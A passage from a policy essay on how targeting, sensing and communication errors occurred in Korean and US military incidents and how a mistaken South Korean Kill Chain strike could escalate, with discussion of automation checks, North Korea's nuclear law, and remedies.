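The aircraft was beyond the range of the rifles and landed undamaged. The airline said the plane had been on its normal route, but the marines thought it was farther north than usual. They were also on edge because North Korea had shelled Yeonpyeong Island seven months earlier, and the defense minister had since told front-line troops to return fire first and report afterward. After the incident, the Marine Corps trained its guards to recognize civilian aircraft.

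Air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was, but the marines had to identify it by sight, in poor light, while strongly expecting an attack. Delegating authority to junior officers creates the same risk unless they also receive the relevant information.

### The wrong coordinates at Pocheon

On March 6, 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters dropped eight 500-pound bombs on a village in Pocheon, about 40 kilometers north of Seoul, during a live-fire exercise with US forces. The city counted 52 people injured, 38 of them civilians, according to The Korea Times' *Two Air Force unit commanders additionally booked over accidental jet bombing* (2025). The bombs also damaged more than 100 properties.

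The mistake began the day before, when one pilot read the target's coordinates aloud while the other typed them into a planning computer. The second pilot entered part of the latitude as 00 instead of 05, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force*. Investigators could not tell whether the first pilot misread the number or the second misheard it. If the digits were minutes of latitude, as is usual in aviation, the mistake moved the target about 9.3 kilometers south.

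The error survived several chances to catch it:

- **The planning computer.** It calculated the ground's altitude at the wrong location. The pilots replaced that figure with the 2,035 feet in their training plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force Friendly Fire Incident*, and so removed a clue that the location was wrong.
- **The printed card.** Pilots normally print the coordinates from the computer and check them. The printout failed, so the second pilot wrote out a card by hand with the correct coordinates. Neither pilot compared it with the screen.
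- **The transfer to the aircraft.** A data cartridge loaded the wrong coordinates into the first jet. The second jet's cartridge malfunctioned, and its pilot typed in the correct ones from the card. The two jets took off with different targets, and nobody compared them.
- **The view from the cockpit.** The first pilot noticed that the terrain looked different from the practice flight, but trusted the display and kept going to meet the scheduled bombing time.
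- **The controller on the ground.** The first pilot reported seeing the target without having done so, and the controller gave final approval on the strength of that report, as The Korea Times' *Air Force reaffirms pilot error in fighter jet bombing interim probe* (2025) recounts.

The second jet had the right target but dropped its bombs when the first did, because its pilot was concentrating on staying in formation.

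A long list of checks can look much safer than it is. Suppose each of three checks misses a wrong coordinate 10 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if people relax after the first check and miss the error half the time at each of the next two, all three miss it 2.5 percent of the time, 25 times as often. At Pocheon, the last check added little protection because the controller had no evidence except the pilot's word.

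Military controllers noticed something wrong as soon as the bombs fell at 10:04, and the pilots identified the error at about 10:07. The head of the Air Force Operations Command did not hear about it until 10:21, and the Air Force told the media nearly 90 minutes after the bombing. The staff had spent the time confirming that the bombs were theirs. In the 17 minutes before the commander learned of the mistake, a launcher exposed for 16 minutes could have come out and fired.

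The Air Force has since dismissed two unit commanders, and military investigators treated them and the pilots as criminal suspects. It has also required pilots to confirm coordinates with each other before the final attack run, and assigned a controller to verify them separately. These checks compare two records of the target, which makes them better than another reminder to be careful. But they take time, and the pilots at Pocheon had skipped the visual check because they were short of time.

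### The missile that came down near Gangneung

On the night of October 4, 2022, South Korean and US forces fired missiles in response to North Korea's launch over Japan that morning. At about 11 p.m., a South Korean crew fired a Hyunmoo-2C, a longer-range missile from the same family as the ballistic missiles that the Kill Chain depends on. It flew the wrong way and crashed inside an air base near Gangneung, on the east coast.

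The propellant burned, but the warhead did not explode, and nobody was hurt. The nearest homes were about 700 meters from where the warhead landed. Residents saw flames and heard explosions, and posted videos asking whether war had started. The military did not explain publicly until about 7 a.m., eight hours later. It apologized and suspected a fault in the missile's equipment. South Korean and US crews successfully fired four American ATACMS missiles later that night.

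Better targeting software would not have prevented this crash, because the crew had aimed the missile correctly. One failure is also too little evidence to judge how reliable the Hyunmoo-2C is. The eight-hour silence is more worrying because, in a crisis, people outside the base, including local officials, could easily have mistaken the fire for the start of a North Korean attack.

### The school in Minab

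A US missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. At least 156 people died, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to the UN investigation described in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and its building had once been part of that base. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command worked out the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. More recent evidence was available. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image taken three months before the strike that shows a wall separating the school from the base and people standing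 in front of the building.

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record.

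The US military's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old, but senior commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to CNN's sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* described a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

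Analysts might have had time to recheck the old entries. If 300 of 1,000 targets carried such an alert and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each with a recent image, twenty analysts would finish in seven and a half hours. The school was a fixed building in a planned opening attack, so commanders had far longer than that before the war began. South Korea would face the same problem with the command posts and tunnel entrances that its staff map in peacetime. The problem matters less for a launcher that a drone has just found, although the commander would still rely on old records of who lives nearby.

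No published finding shows that AI put the school on the target list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes US forces' use of the Maven software in the campaign, which makes AI involvement possible but does not show that AI played a part in targeting the school. Semafor's sources blamed people and old data. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

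In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone 2026, Antiwar.com), the mission concluded that US forces had intentionally targeted the school building, and it rejected the explanation that a stray weapon from the attack on the base had hit it. This is compatible with the account of outdated data, because a force can aim precisely at a building it wrongly believes to be military. The investigators also called the conduct of US forces reckless, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), and the ignored alerts make that charge much harder to rebut.

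The American military has been slow to give its own account of the strike. A US official told AP (2026) that it had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An outside officer submitted an investigation to Central Command in April. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, while another source said the two could have run at the same time. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Central Command tightened its targeting procedures, but the delay kept lessons from officers who were still choosing targets.

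### What automation would catch, repeat or spread

The table sorts the cases by the step where the first important failure occurred.

| Step | Cases | What automation could catch | What it could repeat or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Japan, November 2022 and April 2023 | A track that another country's radar contradicts | A false path, sent to millions before anyone reviews it |
| Identification | Airliner, 2011; Minab, 2026 | An airliner's transponder signal; a school on a public map | An outdated label, copied to every new target list |
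| Data entry | Pocheon, 2025 | Two jets with different targets, or a target outside the range | One wrong number, loaded into every weapon |
| Communication | Hawaii and NHK, 2018; J-Alert, October 2022; Seoul, 2023 | An alert for a place that no missile threatens | A false alert, sent faster and to more people |
| Weapon | Gangneung, 2022 | Some faulty parts, in a test before launch | The same hidden fault, in several missiles fired together |

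Most of the useful checks are simple comparisons that need no AI. A program could have measured the distance between the two jets' targets at Pocheon and halted. It could also have rejected any target outside the training range, though that rule would be useless in a war, when targets could be almost anywhere in North Korea.

Comparing two records can catch an error only if the records are independent. At Pocheon, the second jet had the right coordinates because its automatic transfer failed and the pilot typed them in by hand. If both cartridges had worked, they would probably have loaded the same wrong target, and the two jets' coordinates would have matched. At Minab, each review that relied on the old record would have made the target look better confirmed without adding any evidence. Lawfare argues that AI produces bad results from bad data at unprecedented speed and scale. The Minab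 database fits the point about bad data well, and a program that drew 1,000 targets from such a database could spread its errors much faster than a few analysts could.

People also have to act on the software's warnings. The pilots overwrote the altitude, the officer in Hawaii clicked through the prompt, and the commanders in the Iran war bypassed the alerts. A program could block a strike until a second person had resolved the warning. In the Kill Chain, such a block would sometimes delay a justified strike until after the launcher had fired, so planners would have to reserve blocks for serious discrepancies, such as two sensors placing the target kilometers apart.

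### Why the errors stayed contained

None of these errors started a war, partly because of good safeguards and partly because of luck. The false alerts instructed people to take shelter and did not order anyone to fire. In Hawaii, the military also had its own sensor data and could dismiss the alert within minutes. The marines' rifles could not reach the airliner, the Hyunmoo's warhead did not explode, and the bombs at Pocheon fell on South Korea's own territory. The strike on Minab harmed the people in the school, and the only reason it did not start a war is that one had already begun that morning.

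A mistaken Kill Chain strike would have few of these protections, because a working weapon would hit North Korea before any fighting had begun.

Two court cases in 2026 concerned flights that crossed the border. In June a Seoul court sentenced former president Yoon Suk Yeol and his defense minister to 30 years in prison over drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024. It found that they had tried to manufacture a national emergency by provoking a North Korean attack, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). Checks on coordinates and target identity would not have stopped those flights, because the drones went where their senders intended.

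In September another court gave a graduate student a suspended eight-month sentence for flying civilian drones over the area around Kaesong, just north of the border. Choi Ui-jong (최, 2026) reported in *‘북한 무인기 침투’ 대학원생 실형은 면했다… 1심 징역 8월·집행유예 2년* ("Student in North Korea Drone Case Avoids Prison") that the student had evaded the South Korean military's air-defense surveillance. North Korea did not attack in either case. But its air defense crews would have had trouble telling a student's drone from one that a president had sent, and South Korean commanders could not have warned those crews about a flight their own surveillance had missed.

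## What a mistaken strike could set off

Suppose South Korean sensors detect a raised missile near Wonsan during a crisis. The president approves a strike, and ballistic missiles destroy the vehicle five minutes later. But North Korea was not about to attack, and the vehicle was a decoy, a launcher on a training drive or a launcher set up for a test. North Korea's leaders would then have to judge the South's intentions, probably with worse information than the South had about theirs.

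### What Pyongyang would see

The first signs of a strike for North Korean commanders would be an explosion, a crew that no longer answers its radio and perhaps a brief radar track. None of these would show whether more missiles were coming. By Jung's figures, South Korea would need about eight ballistic missiles for a 90 percent chance of destroying one launcher, so even a strike on a single launcher could look like the start of a bombardment. The South would probably also put its other missile units and fighters on alert in case the North retaliated, and to Pyongyang that could look like preparation for a second wave.

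North Korean leaders would also know that the crew had no order to attack. Seoul might sincerely call the strike self-defense, but Kim Jong Un might find it easier to believe that the South had planned a war than that it had misread a drill.

| What the strike destroys | Likely loss | Most dangerous interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | A cheap dummy, perhaps a few soldiers | The South has begun destroying the missile force |
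| Training launcher | A crew and a vehicle | The South attacks without provocation |
| Missile meant for a test | A crew, engineers, perhaps senior officials | The South tried to kill Kim |

A strike on a test launcher would be the most dangerous of these mistakes, because Kim often attends tests. Panda (2022) warns in *South Korea’s “Decapitation” Strategy Against North Korea Has More Risks Than Benefits* that years of South Korean threats to kill Kim could lead the North to mistake other strikes for attempts to kill him. South Korean forces might, for example, hit an underground facility without knowing that Kim was nearby.

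### North Korea's nuclear law

North Korea adopted its current nuclear law in September 2022. Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* reports that Kim cited the Kill Chain at the time as a sign that the situation was getting worse. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarizes the law's five conditions for using nuclear weapons, several of which a mistaken strike on a launcher could arguably meet.

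| Condition, in summary | Could a mistaken strike meet it? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear or other mass-destruction attack has happened or is imminent | Only if the North misjudged the warhead or expected a nuclear follow-up |
| A strike on the leadership or nuclear command, nuclear or not, has happened or is imminent | Yes, if Kim was nearby or the North expected more strikes |
| A lethal attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent | Yes, if the North counts launchers as strategic |
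| Nuclear use is unavoidable to stop a war from expanding and seize the initiative | Yes, if the North thinks war has begun |
| A catastrophic crisis threatens the state and its people | Unlikely after one strike |

CSIS calls this a remarkable departure from the 2013 law, which was about deterring and responding to attacks by nuclear states. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, thinks the central tenets of the strategy are unchanged. Both may be right, since North Korea could have had plans for nuclear first use before it put them into law. The new wording still matters for mistaken strikes because it covers attacks with conventional weapons and attacks that leaders merely believe are imminent.

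The five conditions permit nuclear use, but another clause requires it if an attack endangers the nuclear command system. In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets this as an order that Kim prepares beforehand and people carry out, because the law also assigns officials to assist him from decision to execution. Surviving officials would probably not be expected to reconsider the order. Destroying one launcher should not trigger this clause, but hitting a command post, which the Kill Chain also targets, might.

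The law also requires nuclear forces to be ready to launch on command at any time. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean professor and former government adviser, writes that this requires a higher alert level than most small and medium nuclear powers maintain. A high alert level would leave less time to discover that a strike had been a mistake.

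Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that North Korea published a revised constitution in November 2026 that strengthens Kim's authority over nuclear forces. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that the constitution also abandons reunification and treats the South as a separate country. Kim could still delegate the power to launch during a crisis. Panda compares this to the 1950s, when American presidents authorized some field units to use nuclear weapons if the president could not be reached. Delegation would make killing Kim less likely to stop a nuclear attack, but it would also let more officers act on a misreading.

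### Restraint, delay and retaliation

North Korea could choose not to retaliate. If the South had destroyed a decoy and killed nobody, Pyongyang could keep quiet or boast that the South had wasted its missiles. Kim would have good reasons to hold back, since losing one launcher would barely weaken a force that received 250 of a single type in 2024, while a war could end his government. James Park notes in *From Punishment to Denial* (2025) that South Korea's 2023 defense budget of about $48 billion was roughly twice the size of the North's estimated economy.

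Kim could also retaliate later. North Korea lost a naval skirmish with the South in November 2009 and torpedoed a South Korean warship the following year. The sinking may have been revenge, but James Park considers several explanations plausible. If it was revenge, the delay left months for diplomacy that an immediate missile salvo would not allow.

North Korea might respond quickly but in a limited way, by firing artillery at a South Korean base. *Lost Seoul?* (2025) uses a model of an artillery exchange to argue that the North's guns are far weaker than the public believes. If so, conventional retaliation would do less harm to Seoul. But weaker artillery might not calm a crisis, because a North Korean leader who doubts that it can stop the South has more reason to consider nuclear weapons.

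CSIS's *South Korea's Offensive Military Strategy and Its Dilemma* describes an escalation that begins when the South responds to a limited North Korean attack by hitting the command post responsible. Pyongyang mistakes this for the start of an attempt to destroy the government and prepares to use nuclear weapons. The South detects the preparations and activates the Kill Chain. A mistaken strike on a launcher could lead directly to the same misreading and nuclear preparations in Pyongyang. North Korea might disperse its launchers to protect them, and South Korean analysts would then see real movements that looked like the attack they had feared.

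Either government could interrupt this sequence. James Park writes that Washington and Seoul chose not to retaliate for the North's two deadly attacks in 2010 because they feared a larger conflict, although South Korean marines did return artillery fire during the second. Restraint would be harder for Seoul after a mistaken strike, because it might have to absorb retaliation for its own error while persuading Pyongyang that it would not strike again. An apology would be more convincing if South Korean units visibly stood down, but standing down would leave them exposed if the North attacked anyway.

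The 2026 war with Iran may have made such assurances harder to believe. Chung-in Moon, a former South Korean presidential adviser, argues in a May 2026 commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research school, that American attacks on Iran during negotiations deepened Pyongyang's distrust. He expects North Korea to improve its ability to strike US bases preemptively. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) warns that the war may lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons sooner. Both forecasts are based on another country's war.

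### The missiles in the concrete bunkers

South Korea's short-range missiles, called KTSSMs, at three fixed sites could add to the pressure. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis revealed the sites in the journal *Survival* in 2026 and put the number of missiles at 304. Eveleth gives more of the evidence on Arms Control Wonk. The two analysts matched an official photograph to satellite images of a missile base near Seoul, then found similar bunkers at two other bases. Images taken during construction showed 38 launch bays, each with room for two stands of four missiles, which gives 38 × 8 = 304. The sites hold that many KTSSMs only if the South has filled every bay with them.

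The sites are 60 to 90 kilometers from the border, beyond the range of ordinary North Korean artillery but well within range of its nuclear-capable missiles. The bunkers at each site stand close together above ground. Eveleth calculates the chance that one warhead would destroy all three buildings at a site with the same bell-curve formula that applied to Jung's ballistic missile:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

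CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius that contains half the shots. Suppose a 10-kiloton warhead destroys such buildings within 180 meters, and the missile has a CEP of 80 meters. Then

1 − 0.5^((180/80)²) = 1 − 0.5^5.06 ≈ 0.97

The missile has about a 97 percent chance of landing within 180 meters of its target, close enough to destroy it, provided the missile works and no interceptor stops it. That radius assumes buildings that can withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. Eveleth thinks the buildings at these sites can withstand less than 30 pounds per square inch, which widens the radius to 420 meters and raises the chance above 99.99 percent. Three warheads could probably destroy all three sites. With a conventional warhead that had to land within, say, 10 meters, the same missile would succeed only about 1 percent of the time.

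Eveleth and Lewis conclude that South Korea either doesn't expect a nuclear attack on the sites or, more likely, plans to fire the missiles before one arrives. South Korea's top officer spoke of using them to "proactively respond", which Eveleth considers a euphemism for preemption.

Shin Seung-ki, a researcher at KIDA, disagrees. Shin says South Korea would use the missiles if deterrence failed, to neutralize nuclear-capable missiles and other forces that could attack it. Shin adds that "we do not approach this from a preemptive strike standpoint." Eveleth calls this nonsensical, because the missiles are meant to destroy the North's forces before they can act.

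Eveleth is right that South Korea has a preemptive doctrine, and CSIS describes the Kill Chain as preemptive. But these particular missiles may not be for the first strike. South Korea could plan to fire them after the North's first launch but before a nuclear warhead reached the bunkers. That would fit Shin's statement, but crews would have only about three minutes if the warhead came from 200 kilometers away.

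North Korea could not tell these plans apart from the outside. It might also fear that the missiles were aimed at Kim. The basic KTSSM has a range of 180 kilometers and could not reach Pyongyang, which is roughly 220 to 235 kilometers from the sites, but a longer-range version could. South Korea censored the parts of its photograph that might have shown which version was inside. After a mistaken strike, Kim would have a reason to destroy the sites quickly, and South Korean commanders would have a reason to fire the missiles before losing them.

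### How sure a commander should be

A commander can express these risks as a minimum level of confidence, as in the earlier weapon-assignment example. Let p be the chance that the North is really about to attack, C the cost of a mistaken strike and B the harm that a correct strike averts. Striking does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal at

p* = C/(C + B)

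With C = 100 and B = 25, p* is 100/125, or 80 percent. The commander should hold fire if the evidence supports less than 80 percent confidence.

The two costs are related. Suppose a full North Korean attack would cause 250 units of harm. If a mistaken strike has a 40 percent chance of provoking that attack, C is 100. If a correct strike prevents 10 percent of the attack, B is 25. The 250 cancels out, so

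p* = chance of provoking the attack ÷ (chance of provoking it + share prevented)

A more terrible attack therefore does not, by itself, justify striking on weaker evidence, because it also makes the consequences of a mistake worse.

The share prevented depends on how many launchers the South finds and destroys. With the chance of provocation still at 40 percent, the threshold changes like this:

| Share of the attack prevented | B | Confidence required |
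|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 44% |
| 10% | 25 | 80% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 89% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 98% |

B falls when a strike misses launchers, because the survivors can still fire. With Jung's inputs and 250 launchers, the best weapon prevented about 5 percent of the attack, so striking would require 89 percent confidence that North Korea was preparing to attack. In the earlier Bayes example, confidence after the crisis alarm was 91 percent, just enough to strike. But if the detector often mistook defensive movements for attack preparations, confidence after the alarm was only 35 percent. Better detection could strengthen the evidence and raise the share of launchers destroyed.

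The chance of provoking a war matters just as much. An adviser who thinks Kim would almost certainly show restraint might put that chance at 5 percent. If a correct strike would prevent 10 percent of the attack, the threshold falls to 33 percent, far below the near certainty that some lawyers require. Advisers who agree on every sensor reading could therefore disagree about whether to strike because they estimate the risk of war differently.

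The formula also assumes a correct strike always reduces the harm. If North Korea meant to fire one conventional missile but responded to the strike with a nuclear salvo, B would be negative. The strike would do more harm than good even if the commander was certain the attack was coming.

### Whether speed deters

Supporters of the Kill Chain argue that a fast and accurate force would make war less likely. Ju Hyung Kim (2025), in *How South Korea can deter North Korea’s nuclear gambit*, wants South Korea to be ready to strike preemptively with conventional weapons. If Kim Jong Un expects the South to destroy his launchers before they fire, he gains less by ordering an attack. War on the Rocks' *South Korea’s Conventional Forces Buildup* contrasts this view with the fear that the same weapons could accidentally escalate a crisis.

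Suon Choi accepts that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping South Korea find and identify targets, but thinks it is too early to say whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Imperfect software could cause unintended escalation, and so could an attack on a weapons network. If one hub connects many weapons, a limited cyberattack or jamming attack on it could disable much of the system. South Korea or the United States might then take the attack for the start of something larger and respond more forcefully.

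Choi argues that Pyongyang may use nuclear weapons too early if it fears that AI could help the South destroy its arsenal and believes it has little time to decide.

The confidence formula shows why, because it also applies to Kim's decision to fire. C is the harm he would suffer by starting a war when the South was not going to attack, and B is the harm he would avoid by firing before the South struck. Suppose C is 100. If he expects B to be 10, he needs 91 percent confidence that a South Korean strike is coming. If he expects B to be 50, he needs only 67 percent.

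A better Kill Chain can thus discourage a planned attack while making an attack launched out of fear more likely. Which effect matters more depends on how a war would start. James Park reports a consensus among experts that North Korea is unlikely to seek war because it is so much weaker than the alliance. If they are right, the greater danger is that Kim starts a war because he thinks the South is about to, and Choi's warning deserves more weight than the promise of deterrence. Choi's mechanism is plausible, but no recorded crisis has tested it.

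Kim's fear would depend on how well he believes the software works, which could differ from how well it actually works. If South Korea exaggerated the software's accuracy, Kim could become more likely to fire early, even if the software did not help South Korea destroy many more launchers.

### Possible remedies

**Threats and exercises.** Panda would stop emphasizing threats to Kim's life and rely more on making limited nuclear attacks unlikely to succeed. James Park would also scale back preparations for preemptive strikes and make exercises more defensive. These changes could make a mistaken strike look less like an attempt to kill Kim, though he might not trust them while the missiles remained in place. In August 2026, President Trump ordered the exercises scaled back, calling them an "inappropriate and hostile" signal to the North, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean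 Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026). North Korea still held a large live-fire drill in September.

Choi recommends crisis communications between Seoul, Washington and Pyongyang. A call could help most after a mistaken strike, if the South could quickly explain that it had hit one target by mistake and had ordered no more strikes. But after the Pocheon bombing, the head of the Air Force Operations Command did not learn of the mistake for 17 minutes. South Korea would need officers who could recognize an error quickly, a prepared message and someone in Pyongyang willing to answer. North Korea stopped answering the South's regular calls in April 2023. Before a strike, calling to ask about a raised missile would be less useful, because a North Korean officer planning an attack would say it was a drill.

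If North Korea announced its tests and drills, analysts could dismiss many harmless movements. In the earlier peacetime example, if it announced nine in ten of the harmless ones, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 100, but the chance that an alarm over an unannounced movement was real would rise from 9 percent to 49 percent. A forgotten notice could then be dangerous, because it could make a harmless movement look like an attack. North Korea could also use a false notice to hide an attack, and it has little reason to give up surprise. South Korea could announce its own launches without waiting for an agreement, which would at least make them easier for the North to interpret.

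**Survivable basing.** South Korea could reduce the pressure it faces to fire first by spreading its missiles out. If each of the 38 launch bays stood at least a kilometer from the next, North Korea would need about 38 warheads to destroy them instead of three. That would use up a large share of its arsenal, which Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates at 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. Stronger concrete would help little, since even bunkers built to withstand 200 pounds per square inch would have only a 3 percent chance of surviving the 10-kiloton attack described above. Mobile launchers would be even harder to target than dispersed bays, but they need more crews and security, and Pyongyang might mistake their movements for preparations to attack.

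**Missile defense.** Interceptors can make it less dangerous to wait for better evidence. If they stopped 80 percent of the missiles, B would fall from 25 to 5, because they would have stopped most of the missiles that a strike destroys. C would fall less, because interceptors cannot stop a ground war. If C fell from 100 to 60, the required confidence would rise from 80 to 92 percent. Supply limits this protection, since firing two interceptors at each of 1,000 missiles would take 2,000. Joon Ha Park (2026), in *South Korea’s missile defense push raises new questions over wartime stocks*, questions whether Seoul can field and replace enough while its manufacturers work through a growing backlog of foreign orders. Shelters and dispersed airfields would help even after interceptors ran out.

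**Alliance limits on AI.** Choi proposes that South Korea and the United States agree on safeguards for AI in their combined operations. For example, they could require software recommendations for a strike to include evidence that a drill would not normally produce, as suggested earlier. They could also require commanders to see the strongest evidence against a strike. Each country could check the other's records. The South Korean officials who wanted to keep Strategic Command independent of Washington might resist.

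North Korea could not verify these limits, so they would do more to prevent a mistaken strike than to reassure Kim. Choi hopes AI monitoring of the border could give both sides accurate data and reduce false alarms. That might help with disputes over troops or mines along the front line, but a launcher near Wonsan would be too far north for border cameras to detect.
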